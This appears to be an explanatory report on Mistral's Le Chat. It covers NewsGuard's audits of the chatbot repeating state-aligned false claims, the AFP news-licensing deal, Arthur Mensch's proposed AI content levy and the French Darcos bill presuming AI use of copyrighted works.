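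NewsGuard has also tested Le Chat on its own. In a July 2025 test for the newspaper Les Echos, Le Chat repeated false claims about France and President Emmanuel Macron 58.3% of the time in English and 39.58% in French. *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) describes a further audit from April 2026. NewsGuard tested the free version of Le Chat on ten false claims about the war in Iran, presenting each in three ways and two languages. Russian, Chinese or Iranian state-aligned sources had started or spread the claims.

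| Type of prompt | False answers in English | False answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question about the claim | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Question that assumes the claim is true | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Request to write the claim up for sharing | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All prompts | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The headline figure of 50% is therefore a poor guide to how often Le Chat misinforms someone who simply wants to know what happened. Requests to write up a false story mainly test whether a chatbot refuses to produce propaganda, and better sources would not necessarily change that. Le Chat did much better on the neutral questions, which are closer to what Mensch promised. But with only ten questions per language, the true error rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

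The middle row is more worrying for Mistral, because people often ask questions that contain a mistaken assumption, and a good news source should help a chatbot correct it. NewsGuard wrote one prompt as if a false story about a typhus outbreak on the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle were true. Le Chat confirmed the story and cited a site from the Pravda network, which spreads pro-Kremlin propaganda. It also confirmed a claim that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had bought a "doomsday plane", citing a fake news site registered one day before it published the story.

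Blachez's article does not mention AFP, so readers cannot tell whether Le Chat searched the agency's stories before giving these answers, or whether AFP had covered the claims. The examples do suggest that Le Chat must both have access to a reliable source and use it over an unreliable one. Mistral has not explained how Le Chat selects sources. The company did not reply to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

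A better test would be to ask Le Chat many ordinary news questions twice, once with AFP's stories and once without. If the module can be disconnected, as Mensch said, Mistral could easily run this test. Neither its announcement nor NewsGuard's audits include such a test. The April 2026 audit covered only the free consumer version, whereas Mensch had emphasised the benefits for companies. For now, nobody outside Mistral can say whether the agreement made Le Chat's answers more accurate.

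### Is the agreement still running?

The feature lasted until at least April 2026, when Mistral's help page still named both AFP and AP, and for a time its reach grew. When Mistral released tools for building AI agents in May 2025, it offered developers a premium search that included both agencies, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. This made AFP's stories available to other companies' software as well as to people using Le Chat. VentureBeat listed ordinary web search at $30 per 1,000 calls, with premium news as a separate item.

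There is less evidence for the period after that. By September 2026 the developer documentation described the premium search as offering news articles through "integrated news provider verification", without naming any agency. Mistral had also renamed Le Chat to Vibe. Mistral AI's *Vibe gets to work* (2026), dated 28 May, presents Vibe as an agent for office work and coding that can manage an inbox or draft documents. The old style of conversation remains as one of its modes.

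The AFP agreement is probably still in force. A multi-year contract signed in January 2025 should last until at least January 2027, and neither side seems to have announced an early end. But the documentation has changed, so as of late 2026 it is unconfirmed whether the product still includes AFP content.

AP is the only other news organisation that Mistral's pages name as a supplier. Mistral and AP do not appear to have announced any terms, so it is unclear whether Mistral has a contract with AP or gets the stories through an intermediary. Either way, Mistral names only two agencies, far fewer than OpenAI's list of partners. This may partly reflect Mistral's priorities. 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) describes it as mainly a supplier to large companies and public administrations, which may care more about searching their own documents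 than about the news.

AFP no longer relies only on individual contracts. It has joined SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), a coalition that the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph's publisher launched in February 2026. According to AFP, the coalition is drawing up common rules for how AI companies may use journalism, and the agency intends to represent news agencies there.

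## What copyright rule does Mensch want for AI training?

Mensch wants AI providers to pay part of their European revenue into a fund for culture. In return, rights holders could no longer sue them for training on material accessible on the web. He proposed this content levy in March 2026, a month after journalists accused Mistral of training on famous books. He has since presented it as an alternative to a French bill that would help authors bring such accusations to court.

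### Mediapart's accusation

Mistral relies on the general text and data mining exception, which covers only works whose owners have not opted out. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, the company's public affairs director, told French deputies in January 2026 that the exception allows Mistral to train its models, as the deputy Emmanuel Maurel records in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026).

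In February the French investigative site Mediapart accused Mistral of training on copyrighted works, including "Harry Potter" and "The Little Prince". An AFP story in Columbia Gorge News reports the accusation and Mistral's reply but doesn't explain how Mediapart tested the models. Mistral told AFP that it "respects the opt-out mechanisms" and has safeguards against including copyrighted material. But it added that some of the works were "especially popular and duplicated many times online", which made them difficult to exclude completely.

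Mistral's explanation comes close to an admission, since it gives a reason the books might be in its data and AFP quotes no denial that they were. It also points to a weakness of the opt-out, because a robots.txt file covers only the website that posts it. A publisher can close its own site to crawlers, but if a fan pastes a chapter into a forum, the crawler checks only the forum's instructions. A developer can therefore obey every robots.txt file and still collect the novel's text.

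The exception also requires lawful access, and Maurel notes that many developers trained on pirate libraries. AFP's story contains no such allegation against Mistral. The chapter on the forum is a harder case because anyone may open the page, but the fan had no right to publish the chapter.

### What can a reproduced passage prove?

Researchers often test whether a model has memorised a book by giving it the start of a passage and checking whether it continues in the author's words. If it produces several pages almost word for word, with web search switched off, the text was almost certainly in the training data. Reproducing a famous opening sentence is much weaker evidence, because the sentence also appears in reviews, quizzes and school essays.

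Even a long passage does not show which copy the model learned from, which might have been a pirated e-book, a lawful edition or many overlapping quotations. "The Little Prince" is an especially awkward example because its copyright status differs within the EU. Its author, Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, died in 1944, so the French text has been in the public domain in most of the EU since 2015, but it is still under copyright in France, so a crawler could have found it on a legal Belgian site.

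A failed test doesn't clear the developer either. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a little-known novelist's whole book could be in the data without the model ever repeating a sentence of it. Such tests therefore work best for famous books and worst for writers who have the least other evidence. Writers and artists complain in a joint article from Scam, a French authors' society (2026), that they cannot show that a particular work was used to train a model while developers keep the training data closed.

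Reproduction can also matter in its own right, as it did when the Munich court ruled against OpenAI over memorised lyrics.

### The content levy

In the Financial Times article *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe*, Mensch complained that American and Chinese companies train at home under permissive or non-existent copyright rules, partly on European works, while European developers face a fragmented legal environment. He thought the opt-out was also failing rights holders. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, he wrote that protected works "continue to spread uncontrollably online" while the legal mechanisms for protecting them are patchy and too complex. Mistral had given much the same explanation for the books in Mediapart's investigation.

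Under his proposal, every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, including those based abroad, would pay a levy based on its revenue. The money would go to a central European fund to invest in new content and support the cultural sectors. The scheme would give providers "legal certainty" by shielding them from liability for training on materials accessible on the web.

Mensch does not want the levy to replace contracts. He expects licensing to grow for uses "beyond training". The AFP agreement, which covers retrieval, is one such deal. A developer would presumably still need a licence to train on a paywalled archive, because the legal protection covers only what is accessible on the web.

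Columbia Gorge News quotes Mensch saying the levy would reflect providers' "use of content publicly available online", but revenue is a poor measure of that. A company that trained its model on a million European novels would pay the same rate as one that trained mostly on computer code. The advantage is that nobody would have to establish what either model was trained on.

### What would Mistral pay?

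ITdaily's *Mistral advocates for ‘content tax’ on AI companies* notes that Mensch did not specify a rate. Herblin-Stoop, a Mistral executive, told AFP that the company suggested 1% to 1.5% of revenue. Torregano's *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture* (2026) gives 3% to 5%. AFP's figure is more reliable because it comes from a named executive.

In his May 2026 testimony to the Assemblée nationale, Mensch gave a target of €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, with about 75% of Mistral's sales coming from Europe. If the levy applied only to European revenue, the calculation would be:

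- €1 billion × 75% = €750 million
- €750 million × 1% = €7.5 million
- €750 million × 1.5% = €11.25 million

At Torregano's rates, Mistral would owe between €22.5 million and €37.5 million. All these sums depend on the company meeting its target.

The levy would cost Mistral, which planned to spend €1 billion on research and development this year, little compared with the liability it could avoid. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about €1.3 billion, to settle a class action by authors. At a rate of 1%, AI providers would need €130 billion in annual European revenue to pay that much into the fund in a year. The comparison is rough because the American case involved millions of pirated books, but it gives an idea of what protection from liability might be worth.

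The fund could grow quickly if Mensch is right about demand. He told the inquiry that within three to four years Europe would spend the equivalent of a tenth of its wage bill on AI, or around €1 trillion. A 1% levy on that would raise €10 billion a year. But Mensch sells AI, and cultural organisations might not want to give up legal claims based on his forecast.

### Objections to the levy

ITPro points out that most creators consider it crucial to be paid individually for their work, which the levy would not do. The fund would invest in new content, so a translator whose past work helped train a model might receive nothing. Mensch could change this and keep the rest of the proposal. Most EU countries already charge a levy on devices that people use for private copying, and collecting societies pay much of the money to individual rights holders.

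It would be harder to preserve consent. An author can now refuse training, at least on paper. If Mensch's shield covers works whose owners have opted out, the refusal has no effect. If it doesn't, developers still have to find and respect opt-outs, and can be sued when a copy slips through, as apparently happened with "Harry Potter". The legal certainty Mensch promises seems to require covering opted-out works.

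Mensch wrote that the fund would "complement, not crowd out" direct relationships between creators and AI companies. That is plausible for retrieval, because developers need today's news from a reliable supplier. But few developers would buy a training licence for web pages that the levy already allowed them to use, so publishers would probably lose most of that market.

On 10 March 2026, shortly before Mensch's article appeared, the European Parliament adopted a resolution opposing a similar idea, a global licence that would let providers train in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Mensch's levy would vary with revenue, so it is not strictly a flat fee, but it would still buy a general permission. The Parliament wanted voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual creators and small firms, with a right to exclude works and some payment for past use. Axel Voss, who steered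 the resolution through, also promised developers legal certainty, but through rules on which works they may use and how to license them.

The resolution would also address Mensch's complaint about foreign competitors differently, by applying EU copyright law to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. In principle, that would remove the advantage of training in the United States or China, but it would be hard to enforce because a European court would need evidence about datasets held abroad. The resolution is not binding, and only new EU legislation could introduce either approach.

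French rights holders were divided. Torregano reports that Sacem, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, cautiously welcomed the levy, while producers preferred voluntary licences. He compares the proposal to a fund that Google came up with in 2013, mainly to defend itself against pressure from rights holders.

### The Darcos bill

French senators had a different plan, which Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026) sets out in three steps. The government would first bring rights holders and AI companies together to negotiate. If that failed, the Senate would legislate for a presumption of use, and if the presumption also failed, it would tax AI providers' revenue in France. The talks ran from June to November 2025 and produced no shared solution, so Senator Laure Darcos and her colleagues moved to the second step.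 The Senate passed their bill unanimously in April 2026.

The bill has a single article, which applies to civil cases and works as follows:

1. A rights holder presents the court with a sign that an AI provider used the work. The sign may relate to the development or deployment of the system, or to its output.
2. If the sign makes use plausible, the court presumes that the provider used the work.
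3. The provider can defeat the presumption by proving that it did not.

The Senate's examples of signs that a work was used include a reproduced extract, a resemblance between the work and the output, technical evidence about the model's data supply, and output in the author's style. Output in an author's style is weak evidence, because a model can pick up a style from reviews and imitations. Judges would have to decide how much such output is enough to make use "plausible".

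The presumption would establish only that a provider used a work, not that it broke the law. The Senate's committee replaced "exploited" with "used" because "exploited" touched on the reproduction right, which is a matter for the EU. A developer found to have used a work could presumably still rely on the text and data mining exception if the author had not opted out. The Conseil d'État, which advises the French state on legislation, found no constitutional or European obstacle to the bill, subject to some adjustments.

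### Mensch's case against the bill

Mensch restated his opposition in a LinkedIn post shortly before the National Assembly was due to debate the bill in November. Le Fil IA's *IA et droit d’auteur* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in the French magazine Next, reports that he cited technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence, and preferred a tax. According to Atlantico's *Loi Darcos et IA* (2026), an opinion piece by the engineer Anaël Baulard, he also said that the bill would affect where Mistral chooses to locate.

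The argument from competitiveness has some merit, even though the bill makes no exception for foreign companies and OpenAI would face the same presumption in a French court. Baulard fears that the bill would mainly hurt companies that train in France. Copyright law generally depends on where the copying takes place, and Mensch told the May inquiry that Mistral was training its new generation of models in France. An American company that copied the same books in Texas could argue that French law doesn't govern the copying.

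The defence argument builds on Mensch's earlier statement to the same inquiry that AI is now central to military operations and that a country which imports it risks being refused access. Mistral works with the French armed forces ministry. But the bill threatens national defence only if its costs would seriously weaken Mistral, and none of the reports of his post estimates those costs. The wider digital industry warned that some AI models might leave France, but Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, notes that it gave no examples.

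*Mistral, c'est la France, la France, c'est Mistral* (Journal du Net, 2026), an article supported by all the cultural sectors, rejects the choice between technological and cultural power. Its signatories cite an estimate from the public investment bank Bpifrance that the cultural and creative industries account for €143 billion of value added and 1.7 million jobs. The estimate shows that culture is economically important, but not how much of it AI training puts at risk or how much the bill would protect.

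### Proving that a model did not use a work

Opponents also object that the bill would be impossible to comply with. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that developers would have to prove a negative, which would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI. The Senate's summary rejects this objection on the grounds that processing data on a massive scale is these companies' business.

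The Senate is mostly right about text, because a developer that has kept its datasets can search them for sentences from a novel. Translations, close paraphrases and edited images are harder to find, and a developer may no longer have the data behind an old model. It might also have to show a court datasets that it regards as trade secrets. The task is harder still for a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model. Because the bill covers providers of AI systems as well as models, the start-up might have to answer for training data it has never seen.

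Famous books would pose a different problem for Mistral, which has already said that it cannot fully exclude works that people copy all over the web. If a search of its data found "Harry Potter", the dispute would shift from whether Mistral could prove the book was absent to whether the copying was lawful.

### Two failed attempts in the Assembly

The bill has not become law. The National Assembly's culture committee approved it without changes in early June, and the full Assembly was due to debate it on 11 June, a day when one of the smaller political groups set the agenda. Such sittings end at midnight, so opponents can block a bill by filing enough amendments. Deputies filed about 110, most of them from the group led by former prime minister Gabriel Attal, and the Assembly never reached a vote. Sacem's chief executive, Cécile Rap-Veber, called this obstruction. Le Fil IA reports suspicions,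 disputed by some in the digital industry, that Mistral had used its ties with Attal's group to prevent a debate. Attal visited Mistral on 28 October and declared his support for the company, but that doesn't show that Mistral asked for the amendments.

The French government's position partly overlaps with Mensch's. Its culture and digital ministers had reservations about the bill, preferred negotiation to lawsuits, and looked to changes in European law. In July, Satellifacts' *IA* (2026) reported that the government wanted to restart talks between the two sides. The senators also want negotiation, but they think AI companies will only agree to pay if they face a credible risk of losing in court. The failure of the 2025 talks gives some support to this view.

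The Socialist group put the bill on its agenda for 19 November. Two days before the debate, the bill had slipped to seventh place and the terms of a possible compromise were still vague (Burnod, 2026, *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d’auteur*). The committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The amendment's terms have had little coverage, so it is unclear whether it would have met any of Mensch's objections. The far-right National Rally then filed a series of amendments to slow the debate, according to Burnod's *PPL Darcos* (2026). The Assembly ran out of time again, and Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) confirmed the next day that deputies had not voted.

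*IA et droit d’auteur* (Burnod, 2026) reported that twelve EU member states were preparing a request on AI and copyright for 20 November, and that French rights holders were already urging President Macron and his government to support a European initiative. On 3 December, *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the French commission overseeing collecting societies had advised seven of them, including Sacem, to agree on common principles for their first licences with AI companies.
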